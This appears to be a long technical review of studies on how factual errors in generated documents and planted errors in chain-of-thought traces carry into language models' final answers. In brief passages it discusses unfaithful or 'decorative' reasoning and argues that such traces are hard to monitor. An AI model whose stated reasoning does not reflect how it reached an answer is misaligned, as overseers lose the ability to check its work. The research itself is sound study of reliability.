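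The best-known scores, 71.6 on TriviaQA and 54.4 on WebQ, come from a larger system that writes ten documents per question and gives them to a separate 3-billion-parameter reader trained on each dataset. To make the ten documents differ, the system first obtains a document for every training question and sorts the question-document pairs into ten clusters. It then writes each of the ten documents after seeing five example pairs from a different cluster. With ten Wikipedia passages instead, the same reader scored 66.3 and 50.8. On Natural Questions, the written documents did worse than the Wikipedia passages, 45.6 against 50.1, mainly because many of the answers change over time, according to Yu and colleagues.

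Generating several documents also gives some protection against a mistake in any one of them. On TriviaQA, the first generated document contained an accepted answer for 69.6 percent of questions, and at least one of the ten did for 82.9 percent. The reader still has to pick the right document, and if all ten share a misconception, they offer no protection against it.

Yu and colleagues checked 100 of the system's answers on Natural Questions by hand. Of these, 49 matched the reference answer. They attributed 29 of the mismatches to faults in the dataset, such as out-of-date or incomplete reference answers. The other 22 were real failures, and in eight of them the documents contained a *hallucination*, a statement the model had made up. These counts do not give a propagation rate, because nobody counted the hallucinations in the documents behind the 49 correct answers.

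The paper prints three such cases:

- Asked who died in the first episode of the television series *Stranger Things*, the model wrote that a monster kills the character Will Byers. The system answered "Will". The right answer is Benny, and Will is still alive at the end of the season.
- Asked who wrote the first declaration of human rights, the model wrote that it was the Virginia Declaration of Rights, by George Mason. The system answered "George Mason", while the reference answer is the Cyrus Cylinder. Mason did draft the Virginia Declaration, so the mistake lies in calling it the first.
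- Asked who played the judge in the film *Good Will Hunting*, the model named the actor Robert Sean Leonard. The right answer is James P. Flynn, but the system answered "Alan Arkin".

The first two are clear cases of propagation. Yu and colleagues also attribute the third wrong answer to the hallucination, but Arkin's name does not appear in the document they print. Another of the ten documents may have named him, or the reader may have made its own mistake.

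### Measuring factuality against the quality of answers

In *Beyond Factuality*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) measure how much the quality of generated text affects the answer. They report in the abstract that lower factuality "does not significantly hinder downstream tasks" and that relevance and coherence matter more than small factual mistakes. Their framework, CONNER, scores each of these properties automatically.

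For factuality, the system takes a document's sentences $s_1$ to $s_m$ and retrieves several pieces of evidence $e_{i,j}$ for each one, mostly from Wikipedia. A natural language inference model, which judges whether one text supports, contradicts or says nothing about another, compares each sentence with its evidence. The score is

$$S_{\text{fact}} = \min_{i}\,\max_{j}\;\text{NLI}(s_i, e_{i,j}).$$

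Each sentence gets the score of its best piece of evidence, and the document gets the lowest sentence score. If three sentences score 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10, the document scores 0.10. The framework also allows the average or maximum sentence score instead of the minimum.

A ranking model trained on hand-labelled data from the Bing search engine scores relevance, or how well the text fits the question. Coherence has two scores. The first is the average over sentences of 1 divided by perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a sentence, so this score rewards predictable wording. The second comes from a model that rates how well the sentences of a paragraph connect. Neither measures factual accuracy, so a smooth paragraph naming Sydney as the capital of Australia could score as well as one naming Canberra. Any grader that rewards coherence has this problem.

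Chen and colleagues used the inference model again for their main measure of the result, *validity*. It checks whether the system's answer agrees with the reference answer in question answering, and whether evidence supports the reply in dialogue. They used 500 examples from Natural Questions and 500 from Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations about encyclopedic topics. The background text came from FLAN-T5, LLaMA (an open model by Meta), ChatGPT, or DPR (a system trained to retrieve Wikipedia passages). LLaMA wrote the final answer in every case. The results on Natural Questions, for models given no worked examples when they wrote the text, were as follows.

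| Source of the text | Factually supported | Relevance | Paragraph coherence | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR (retrieved) | 97.8% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 36.9% |
| FLAN-T5 | 58.4% | 0.68 | 0.78 | 32.5% |
| LLaMA | 94.2% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 42.0% |
| ChatGPT | 83.6% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 43.4% |

ChatGPT's text was 14 points less factual than the retrieved passages, but it led to more valid answers. This comparison is the main support for the abstract's claim, but it is weak because the four sources differ in many ways at once. LLaMA's text also led to more valid answers than the retrieved passages, although it was less factual and slightly less relevant, but LLaMA may have benefited from reading its own writing. FLAN-T5's text, by far the least factual, led to the fewest valid answers. In the dialogues, the retrieved passages had almost no relevance (0.09), but replies based on them were valid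 more often than those based on ChatGPT's text (61.5 percent against 59.8). A reply can be true without drawing on the passage, so validity is weaker evidence about the passage in dialogue than in question answering.

Comparing individual documents is more informative, and Chen and colleagues did this with Somers' D, a measure of rank correlation. It is the share of pairs of examples in which the more factual text led to the more valid answer, minus the share in which it led to the less valid one. Among texts written by language models, the correlation between factuality and validity was 0.15 on Natural Questions and 0.24 in the dialogues. Both were statistically significant, and no other property of the text correlated significantly with validity on either task. The correlations for relevance were −0.02 and 0.09, and neither correlation for coherence exceeded 0.07. Relevance did matter for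 retrieved passages on Natural Questions, where its correlation was 0.19. The paper's abstract is a poor guide to its results, since Chen and colleagues accept in their discussion that factual errors in generated text hinder the final task.

Even so, 0.15 is a weak correlation. If no examples tie, it means the more factual text led to the better answer in only 57.5 percent of pairs. The correlation may be weak partly because the score treats all sentences alike, so a document with a false aside can score as badly as one with a false answer.

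In one example from the paper, the question was who wrote the song "The Glory of Love". LLaMA's text correctly named Billy Hill but got side details wrong, and the answer was still "Billy Hill". FLAN-T5's text wrongly named Irving Berlin, and the answer was "Irving Berlin". Another question was what rain, sleet or snow with a high concentration of acids is called. DPR retrieved a passage about ice pellets that contained no errors but didn't mention acid rain, and the system answered "icy rain".

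Retrieved passages often lack the answer. When Yu and colleagues tested DPR on Natural Questions, its top passage contained an accepted answer for only 44.6 percent of the questions. The top passages for the other questions may have been accurate, but a reader could not find the answer in them. Passages that are almost entirely factual can therefore lead to fewer right answers, though this does not mean that false statements are harmless.

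### Why generated text is easy to answer from

When two passages both contain the answer, a reader can still find it more easily in one of them. Yu and colleagues give the example of a question asking which city had Zeus as its patron god. The retrieved passage mentioned that the ancient Olympic Games took place "at the sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia". The generated passage began "Zeus was the patron god of the city of Olympia", which repeats the question almost word for word and adds the answer.

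Lee, Oh and Thorne (2023), in *Knowledge Corpus Error in Question Answering*, tested whether rewriting alone makes a difference. They took passages that human annotators had marked as the right evidence. GPT-3.5 and Claude were given the question and each paraphrased the passages, and then each model answered from the original and from both paraphrases. On average, the paraphrases raised scores by 3.1 percentage points on Natural Questions, by 4.8 on HotPotQA, where a question requires facts from more than one passage, and by 8.0 on StrategyQA, where the reasoning steps are left implicit. They lowered scores by 7.0 points on QASC, a multiple-choice science test.

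Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to paraphrases that drop irrelevant material, combine separate facts and add common sense. One StrategyQA question asks whether Bruce Lee was absent from his university's 1964 graduation ceremony. The source passages report that he dropped out early that year. Claude's paraphrase added that he "probably did not attend", which already answers the question. Some of the gain may therefore come from paraphrases that answer the question rather than clarify the evidence, and a mistake in such an answer would carry over into the final one. The loss on QASC occurred because the paraphrases brought in material about the wrong options and misled the model that read them, which can happen even if every sentence in a paraphrase is true.

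### When the generated document has the wrong answer

Wrong documents can be just as easy to answer from. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave models two conflicting documents, one generated and one retrieved from Wikipedia. They kept each to about 100 words and randomised their order so that neither length nor position would favour one source.

The results cover only a selected set of questions. Each model first answered every question twice, once from each document alone. Tan and colleagues kept a question only if each answer appeared word for word in its own document and exactly one of the two was right. For GPT-4, this left 1,883 of the 12,367 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The generated document led to the right answer on 1,120 of them, and the retrieved document on the other 763. The model then received both documents together.

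GPT-4 answered 91.3 percent of questions correctly when only the generated document was right, but 17.7 percent when only the retrieved document was right. It had answered every question in the second group correctly when given the retrieved document alone. GPT-3.5 scored 91.9 and 14.9 percent, and the gap was similar on TriviaQA.

Following the generated document was reasonable, since it was right more often. GPT-4 had the right answer in its context for every question, but being able to compare documents gained it only two points over always copying the generated document's answer. The two percentages work out to 61.5 percent correct over all 1,883 questions, and always copying would have scored 59.5 percent.

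*Confirmation bias*, a tendency to accept text that agrees with what the model already believes, can't be the main cause of the preference for generated documents. Tan and colleagues asked the models the same questions without any document and kept only the cases in which the answer from memory differed from both documents' answers. The preference was as strong as before. On the 457 such questions for GPT-3.5 where the retrieved document was right, the model gave the generated document's answer 67.8 percent of the time, the retrieved document's 12.9 percent and its own earlier answer 0.9 percent. A model that abandons its remembered answer this readily is also unlikely to use it for silent bypass of an error in the document.

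Tan and colleagues propose two other causes, the first of which is similarity to the question. The generated documents shared more words with the question than the retrieved ones did, even when the generated documents' answers were wrong. The models generally followed the generated document more often on questions where this difference was larger. This is a correlation. The researchers tried to vary similarity directly but found it hard to get a model to write text that answered a question without resembling it.

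The second cause is completeness. Retrieval systems usually split articles into passages of fixed length, so a passage may begin or end in the middle of a thought, while a generated document of 100 words is complete. To test whether this matters, the researchers had the models write longer documents and cut them to the length of the retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, when GPT-3.5 followed one of the two sources, it followed the complete generated document 88 percent of the time. With cut documents, the figure fell to 74 percent. Cutting at the end of a sentence rather than in the middle made hardly any difference, so the completeness of the whole passage mattered more than that of its last sentence. On TriviaQA the fall was smaller, from 82 to 78 percent. Completeness therefore explains only part of the effect, since GPT-3.5 still followed the cut documents about three times out of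 four.

One generated document in the dataset is persuasive in form but contains a visible mistake. The question asks what the Allies in the First World War called the defence line that the Germans knew as the Siegfried Line. The answer is the Hindenburg Line. The document opens with the words of the question and gives the name as the "Westwall". Its next sentence says the line was built between 1936 and 1940, long after that war had ended, so a careful reader could have rejected the document without consulting anything else.

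### Errors in the fact that carries the answer

*Beyond Factuality* and *Blinded by Generated Contexts* sampled different errors, which could explain why they seem to disagree. Chen and colleagues counted false statements anywhere in a document, while Tan and colleagues selected documents whose false statement was the answer itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of 1,000 generated documents contain an error, and that the error concerns only side details in 150 of them and the answer in 50. A reader that accepts everything in the documents will give 50 wrong answers because of these errors. For the same reader, a study of all 200 flawed documents would find that a quarter of the errors reach the final answer, while a study of only the 50 would find that all of them do.

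Only the 50 errors in the answer test whether a reader can recover. GPT-4 recovered from fewer than one in five errors of this kind when a second document contained the right answer.

Combining retrieved and generated documents can still improve a reader's average score. Yu and colleagues found that a reader trained on both kinds scored 5.7 points higher on average than with retrieved documents alone, and 4.4 points higher than with generated ones alone. The right answer is more likely to be present when there are two sources, and this can outweigh the losses when they conflict. Tan and colleagues' readers were not trained on both kinds, and such training could have taught them when to trust each source.

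The models in these experiments date from 2022 to 2024, so their exact percentages are out of date, but the methods are still used. *A Survey of Query Optimization in Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2024, revised to cover work up to early 2026) lists HyDE, Query2doc and generate-then-read among the standard techniques. It also describes a shift towards agents that plan their own searches. Unlike a single pass of HyDE, an agent that searches again after reading its first results has a chance to discover that its initial guess was wrong.

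*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a document's relevance separately from that of its truth. Four newer open models from the Qwen3 and OLMo-3 families were given one-sentence documents about well-known facts and told to use a relevant document even if it conflicted with their own knowledge. When asked for the capital of France, they answered "Tokyo" if the document said "The capital of France is Tokyo", but they ignored a document about the capital of Canada and answered "Paris". The models behaved this way in 92 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model and the kind of document, except that one model often refused to answer when the document was irrelevant.

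This result shows that knowing the right answer doesn't protect a model from errors in a document when its instructions put the document first. It doesn't measure how easily current models are misled by their own mistakes, because the errors were planted and the models were following an instruction. The standard generate-then-read prompt, which includes an instruction to refer to the passage, also encourages the model to rely on it, though less strongly.

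It is not always obvious which fact in a document the answer depends on. In the example about the first declaration of human rights, the document was right about who wrote the Virginia Declaration but wrong about whether it came first, and the answer depended on the second point. Questions that require more reasoning also depend on more facts. Answering who wrote "The Glory of Love" requires one name, but working out whether Bruce Lee missed his graduation requires the date of the ceremony, the date he left the university and the assumption that people who drop out do not usually attend. A mistake in any of these could reverse the answer.

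## Experiments that plant an error in the reasoning steps

When an answer depends on a sequence of facts, experimenters can test the steps one at a time. They alter one step in a model's written reasoning, delete everything after it and let the model continue. They then check whether the planted error reached the final answer.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and sampled 100 traces for each question, averaging four sentences each. A second model then rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake. One algebra question asked what percentage of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30 percent own a television and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and chose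 7.2 percent, the correct answer. When the 24 was changed to 20, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67 percent, although 7.2 was slightly closer to 6.

Planting a mistake changed the answer about 52 percent of the time on the algebra set and 7 percent of the time on a set of easy science questions, averaged over the positions of the mistake. Without a trace, the model got 28 percent of the algebra questions and 96 percent of the science questions right, so it seems to have relied on the trace mainly where it could not answer directly. The 52 and 7 percent figures are not propagation rates, because Lanham and colleagues counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Some of the planted mistakes may also have been harmless, since the researchers estimated that the rewriting produced a plausible mistake at least 80 percent of the time.

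### How often the answer goes wrong

To measure propagation itself, Jia and Mu kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the trace and removed everything after it. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a mix of difficult reasoning puzzles). The table gives the share of planted errors that propagated, with the model's accuracy before errors were planted in brackets.

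| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Jia and Mu conclude that the harder a task is for the model, the more tightly the trace constrains the answer, and they argue from this that traces are difficult to monitor. The best support is a comparison between subjects in MMLU, where every question has four options and the planted errors were of the same five kinds. Gemma followed 7.5 percent of the planted errors in high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93 percent, and 52.2 percent in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36 percent.

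The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is less reliable. Two human annotators read 35 continuations that the automatic scoring had labelled as propagation and found that the model had reached the right answer in 40 percent of them. The scoring had mishandled answers that were words or option letters. If the same share of all the propagation labels for BIG-Bench Hard is wrong, the propagation rate falls from 40.9 to about 25 percent, which is only slightly higher than the rate on MMLU. The annotators confirmed every propagation label they checked on MMLU.

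The DeepSeek model has 7 billion parameters and learned to reason at length by imitating the traces of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Jia and Mu treat its results as a partial exception to their rule because fewer errors propagated on MMLU than on GSM8K. But the model was also more accurate on MMLU, so its three propagation rates do rise as its accuracy falls, which fits the rule. Its rates were unusually low, though. With an accuracy of about 40 percent, Llama followed more than 60 percent of planted errors, while the DeepSeek model followed about 5 percent. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of checking. The location of the errors may also have helped. They were planted in the solution that the model writes after it finishes thinking, so if the thinking was still in the context, the model could have copied the right answer from there.

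To measure how often a planted error turns a correct answer into a wrong one, an experiment has to keep only the questions the model first answered correctly. This filter removes a larger share of some datasets than others. Jia and Mu kept 760 of 879 questions from GSM8K but 3,191 of 5,511 from BIG-Bench Hard. On hard questions, some of the correct first answers were probably lucky, and almost any disturbance might have changed them.

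To check whether the planted content caused the wrong answers, Jia and Mu measured what share of the new words in the altered step reappeared in the continuation. On GSM8K the share was 38 percent when the error propagated and 27 percent when the model silently bypassed it. On BIG-Bench Hard the shares were 1.7 and 0.8 percent. The difference is in the expected direction, but the new words reappeared too rarely to show that the error caused most of the wrong answers there.

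It is less clear how the other errors failed to affect the final answer. A grading model sorted these continuations into silent bypass and self-correction, and the share it labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4 to 89 percent depending on the wording of its instructions. The human annotators reviewed 119 sampled continuations that the study had labelled as self-correction and judged 86 to be silent bypasses, usually because the model had gone on without engaging with the false claim. On GSM8K, silent bypass accounted for 94.5 percent even under the original labels. Silent bypass of planted errors is therefore common in this model, although *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found hardly any silent bypass of natural errors.

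### Whether the kind of error matters

Jia and Mu also conclude that the kind of error hardly matters. They compared numerical errors, such as a changed number or a plus sign turned into a minus, with text errors, such as a reversed inference or a confident assertion of a wrong answer. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, the difficulty of the task accounted for 98.8 percent of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8 percent. In the individual propagation rates for Gemma, however, the kind of error appears to matter more. The last three columns are parts of BIG-Bench Hard that require computation.

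| Planted error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic | Boolean expressions | Object counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% | 18.9% | 16.2% |
| Text | 6.5% | 18.6% | 22.6% | 24.2% |

On multistep arithmetic, numerical errors propagated three and a half times as often as text errors. The problem set and the model were the same for both, so problem difficulty can't explain the gap.

The regression did not detect this because of how Jia and Mu set it up. They made multistep arithmetic its own difficulty level, the highest of four, and that level contained only numerical errors, although they had also planted 612 text errors in such problems. With no text errors at that level for comparison, the regression attributed the entire high rate to difficulty. When Jia and Mu merged the level with the rest of BIG-Bench Hard, difficulty still accounted for 97.1 percent of the explained variation.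 But only 939 of the 28,584 continuations had numerical errors in multistep arithmetic, so even a very large effect there makes little difference to the total. The regression also explained only about 11 percent of all the variation, according to a rough calculation from the published counts.

Elsewhere, too, some kinds of error propagated more often than others. In Gemma's GSM8K traces, changed numbers propagated 8.6 percent of the time and swapped operators 2.6 percent. On MMLU, confident assertions of a wrong answer propagated 31.0 percent of the time and contradictions of a factual premise 8.5 percent.

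The size of a numerical error made almost no difference. In multistep arithmetic, errors propagated in 68.1 percent of runs when a number was increased by one and in 66.4 percent when it was doubled. This makes sense if propagation depends mainly on whether the next step uses the number. The next step nearly always does in a long sum, but a changed number is often irrelevant in a puzzle about true and false statements, where text errors did slightly more harm than numerical ones. Difficulty then determines whether the model can get the right value another way. Gemma evidently could for most school problems, but not for long sums.

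### Larger losses on the same school problems

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, found much larger effects on GSM8K. They altered the beginnings of solutions in five ways, using 100 problems for each, and asked 13 models to complete them. Each model also completed the unaltered versions. Arithmetic errors, in which an equation has a false result, did the most damage. The table shows seven of the models.

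| Model | Correct after sound steps | Correct after an arithmetic error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 98% | 92% |
| GPT 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The two smallest models lost more than 50 points, while DeepSeek v3.2 lost six. With 100 problems, differences of a few points between the large models could be chance, but the gap between small and large models is far too wide to be explained by chance.

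Some completions carried the planted error into the final answer, and others did not. In one problem, the partial solution gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56, and the next step was to halve the result. GPT-4o-mini answered 27 instead of 28 without comment. In another, the partial solution gave 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo and used 33. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the partial solution and correct any mistakes, then calculated 33 without mentioning the 89. That case falls between self-correction and silent bypass, which helps explain why graders disagree about the boundary between them.

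The other four alterations did less harm. On average, accuracy fell by 8.6 points when a step switched units, by 2.8 when a false equation was presented as the opinion of the problem's author, by 2.2 when steps were missing, and by 0.4 when the solution contained superfluous remarks. The figure for units should be read with caution, because switching from minutes to seconds does not make a step false, and Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that many of the questions do not say which unit the answer should be in. The superfluous remarks left the correct solution in place. In the printed example about the ages of Rachel and Leah, both the solution and one of the remarks give Rachel's age, which is the answer. This test can show that superfluous remarks rarely distract a model from an answer it has already been given, but it gives little evidence about their effect in an unfinished argument.

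Gemma-2-9B followed only 3.9 percent of the errors that Jia and Mu planted in GSM8K traces, whereas Aravindan and Kejriwal found accuracy losses of more than 50 points on the same set of problems. Differences between the models do not fully explain this gap, because both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. It followed 12.4 percent of the errors in Jia and Mu's experiment, while its accuracy fell by 35 points in Aravindan and Kejriwal's.

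The experiments differ in whose trace they used. Jia and Mu altered a solution the model had written itself and used to reach the right answer, so it had already shown that it could solve the problem. Aravindan and Kejriwal used the reference solutions that come with GSM8K, whether or not the model could solve the problem alone. A correct partial solution helps a weak model, and an error takes away some of that help.

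How much of the loss this explains depends on how well Llama does without help. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 55.3 percent in Jia and Mu's experiment but 86.2 percent in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). If the lower figure applies, losing the help could account for the whole fall from 96 to 61 percent. If the higher figure applies, it accounts for only about 10 of the 35 points, and the error must have misled the model on many problems it could otherwise have solved.

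The two studies' errors also differed in position. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's printed examples, the partial solution stops at the false equation, and the next step depends on its result. To recover, the model has to redo a calculation that the text presents as finished. Jia and Mu also cut the trace after the altered step, but they chose that step by its position in the model's own trace, so it may only have restated a figure from the question. Nearly four fifths of their numerical errors on GSM8K were swapped operators, which seldom propagated. The fairer comparison for Gemma is therefore the 8.6 percent for changed numbers, which is still low.

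Whether the model reads the error as its own or someone else's probably does not explain the larger losses. Tsui found that models correct an error more readily in a user's message than in their own earlier text, so a solution supplied from outside should have made recovery easier. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

### When the model copies the last line

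In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) raises the main objection to these experiments. Many of them give the model a complete solution and ask only for the answer. Solutions to benchmark problems usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24", so corrupting the end of the solution also corrupts that line. The model may then give a wrong answer only because it copied the line.

Garcia tested this on GSM8K with Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model. Corrupting the last third of the solution cut accuracy from 97 to 21 percent, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. When Garcia removed the answer line but kept all the reasoning, corrupting the last third cut accuracy only from 96 to 92 percent. Corrupting the middle third now had the largest effect, lowering accuracy by 6 points.

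A second experiment paired sound or corrupted reasoning with a right or wrong answer line. The same model answered 95 percent of the problems correctly when the reasoning was corrupted and the answer line was right, but only 40 percent when the reasoning was sound and the answer line was wrong. The model could use the reasoning, since it did very well on solutions with no answer line.

The effect of a planted wrong answer depends on the model's size and on the answer's position and wording. When a plain line stating a wrong answer followed sound reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 adopted that answer 59 percent of the time, the 14-billion version 6 percent and the 32-billion version 1 percent. When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the end of the solution to a heading above the question, the 7-billion version adopted it only 2 percent of the time. With a more emphatic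 line at the end of the solution, that version adopted the wrong answer 100 percent of the time.

These models seem to copy when they read a finished solution. When Qwen 2.5-3B was writing its own solutions, it needed its steps. Garcia also interrupted it during the writing and asked for the answer immediately. It was right 2 percent of the time after the first step, 27 percent after the third and 56 percent after the complete solution.

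The objection has less force against tests in which the model continues from the altered step, because the experimenters usually delete the answer line along with everything else after that step. Garcia presents one experiment as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' protocol on GSM8K and concludes that results of the kind they published are an artefact. But Lanham and colleagues did not use GSM8K, and their model wrote the rest of the trace itself after the mistake. In a related test, they reworded only the beginning of each trace to avoid this problem, because the model nearly always stated its answer near the end.

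The planted error can still introduce an answer line into such tests. Confident assertion of a wrong answer had the highest propagation rate of Jia and Mu's five kinds of text error on both MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. When they planted assertions of a wrong number in Llama's GSM8K traces, the model treated the assertion as the end of the solution and wrote nothing more in 97.7 percent of cases. Jia and Mu left those runs out of their main figures because the runs show deference to a stated answer, not how an error spreads through later steps.

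### Early errors and late errors

Researchers disagree about whether an error does more harm early or late in a trace. An early error can corrupt every later step, but it also leaves the model more steps in which to correct it. Zhang and colleagues claim that late errors are worse and call this "late-stage fragility". Their correction method, ASCoT, therefore checks late steps more strictly than early ones.

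Zhang and colleagues planted errors in correct GSM8K solutions by Qwen2.5-7B and had the model resume from the altered step. In four-step solutions, changing a number lowered accuracy by 14.6 points at the second step, 29.6 at the third and 51.7 at the fourth. Garcia's objection undermines the last figure. In an example trace that Zhang and colleagues print, the final step contains both the last sum and the boxed answer. An error in such a step changes the answer directly rather than by spreading through later steps.

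The rise from the second step to the third has no such explanation. However, an appendix to the same paper gives quite different losses for numerical errors, and they barely change with position: 59.9 points at the second step, 60.5 at the third and 61.7 at the fourth. The appendix also reports that swapped operators do more damage later, with a loss of 69.7 points at the second step of two-step solutions and 80.8 at the fourth step of four-step solutions. Both are final steps, so these figures compare short solutions with long ones and don't show whether an early or a late error does more damage within one solution.

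Zhang and colleagues also found that ASCoT's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86.9 to 84.3 percent when they weighted all steps equally. This seems to support the claim that late reasoning is more fragile than early reasoning, but a checker that focuses on the step containing the answer might gain as much accuracy even if the claim were false.

Jia and Mu found the opposite, that earlier errors propagated more often. Across all three question sets, 33.5 percent of errors planted a quarter of the way through the trace propagated, compared with 27.4 percent of those planted halfway and 22.5 percent of those planted three quarters of the way through. Von Recum and colleagues likewise found that early changes did more harm in reasoning models. In Jia and Mu's data, propagation rose from 19.7 percent when one or two steps remained to 41.0 percent when nine or more did, whereas the two-state chain with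 repair predicts that the effect of an early error fades.

Part of that rise may come from harder questions, which may lead to longer traces. The trend disappeared when Jia and Mu looked only at errors with three or four steps remaining, where 29.4 percent of early errors, 23.1 percent of middle errors and 30.6 percent of late errors propagated. The text before the error may also matter. When a late error appears, the model already has most of a sound argument in its context, while an early error follows little more than the question.

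Garcia's results with a different set of problems support the same conclusion. In these 60 artificial problems, the first steps of each solution pick out the relevant quantities and name them, and the last steps do not state the answer. Corrupting the first third of the steps cut the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 80 to 3 percent, while corrupting the last third cut it only to 70 percent. A simple explanation is that the model needed those quantities and could not reliably work them out itself, since it solved only 23 percent of the problems from the question alone. Garcia instead takes the results as further evidence that models are sensitive wherever the solution states the answer, but the first steps here do not state it.

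On this reading, an error's position matters mainly because of what the step contains and whether the model can find the same information elsewhere. A model can often repair an early error in a GSM8K solution because the figures also appear in the question, and in the later steps if the model has the complete solution. A small model that copies the answer line has trouble correcting an error in that line. To separate position from content, an experimenter would have to plant the same false value at different points in one solution and remove the stated answer.

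### Following an error and noticing it

The experiments so far do not show whether a model that follows an error has failed to notice it. *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* (Saffarini, ICML 2026) tested eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on both following errors and noticing them. Each of 30 problems came with four corruptions of the trace: an arithmetic error, a reversed inference, a swapped fact and a deleted step. The models had to give one answer that followed the corrupted reasoning and another that they worked out from scratch.

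In about a fifth of the trials, the planted error did not change the answer the model gave based on its trace, although the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning when asked. Saffarini calls such traces decorative. Overall, 56.1 percent of trials counted as faithful, with 67 to 69 percent for the newest models and 35 to 42 percent for the smallest. Saffarini's test required an answer that followed the corruption, so the higher scores do not mean that newer models are easier to mislead. In *Fragile Thoughts*, where models were free to correct the error, the large ones lost the least accuracy. Saffarini's 1,320 trials come from only 30 problems, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

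Saffarini then asked the models whether a corrupted trace contained an error. They detected the error in 4.1 percent of trials with a hint and 1.5 percent without one. These low rates are hard to reconcile with Gemini 3 Flash's immediate correction of the $89, but detection depended heavily on the layout of the trace. When the traces followed a fixed template of numbered steps, apparent detection rose above 95 percent, because the models could succeed by matching strings of text. Deleting a step also leaves no false statement to find. Even with a detection rate near zero, silent bypass could keep most errors out of the final answer, as it did in Gemma's runs on GSM8K.

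## How models trained to reason at length respond to planted errors

The models in most of these experiments write short solutions. Reasoning models write much longer traces, full of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which gives them more chances to catch a planted error. Jia and Mu's reasoning-trained model followed unusually few planted errors, but two larger studies disagree about how general this is. In one, reasoning models recovered from nearly every change to their traces, while in the other a bad beginning could eliminate most of their accuracy.

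### One altered step in a sound trace

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata tested nine open-weight models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,157 mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine had solved. They cut each model's own trace 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the way through, changed the text before the cut in one of seven ways, and had the model continue from there eight times. A model passed a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

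The table lists the seven changes. The middle column gives the median effect on trace length across the nine models, not counting the inserted text. The last column gives how many percentage points the pass rate on logic problems rose when the researchers added "Wait" after a change at the 10 percent mark.

| Change to the trace | Effect on length | Gain from "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct next step by another model | +6% | 0.6 |
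| Paraphrase of the whole trace so far | −37% | 3.0 |
| Random characters in the last step | +18% | 2.2 |
| Wikipedia paragraph in place of the last step | +158% | 3.2 |
| Wrong next step | +16% | 0.9 |
| False mathematical statement | +20% | 1.1 |
| Opening of a trace on an unrelated topic | +35% | 20.5 |

In most conditions the models solved nearly every problem. With one wrong step planted at the 30 percent mark, eight of the nine models answered at least 94 percent of the logic problems correctly, and the smallest answered 63 percent. The researchers then planted five wrong steps, each separated from the next by a paragraph of the model's own reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 95 percent after one wrong step to 88 percent after five. If each wrong step had independently eliminated 5 percent of its remaining right answers, accuracy would have fallen to $0.95^5$,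 or 77 percent. The later errors did less harm than the first, perhaps because they mostly affected the same few fragile problems.

One of the mathematics problems asks for a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times its original value when a 5 is written in front of it. (The answer is 64, since 564 = 576 − 12.) The researchers inserted the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is always 10 less than the number with the 5 in front. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right", went back to the wording of the problem and carried on. The researchers also print an example of a wrong step for this problem, but the step is true. It restates the problem's condition that 500 plus the number is 12 less than nine times the number. The researchers had a language model write the wrong steps, and if it often failed to make them wrong, the recovery rates are too high.

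Recovery depended much more on which model continued the trace than on which model had written it. When QwQ-32B continued altered traces written by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it solved 97 percent of the problems. The small model solved 67 percent when it continued QwQ-32B's altered traces and 65 percent when it continued its own.

Recovery also takes extra text, which takes time and money. Von Recum and colleagues report an average increase of more than 200 percent, but that figure is for the Wikipedia paragraphs, and two models inflate it. One of them, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote traces five times as long even after a correct step, so errors can't be the main reason for its long traces. For the other eight models, a wrong step lengthened the traces by 9 to 32 percent.

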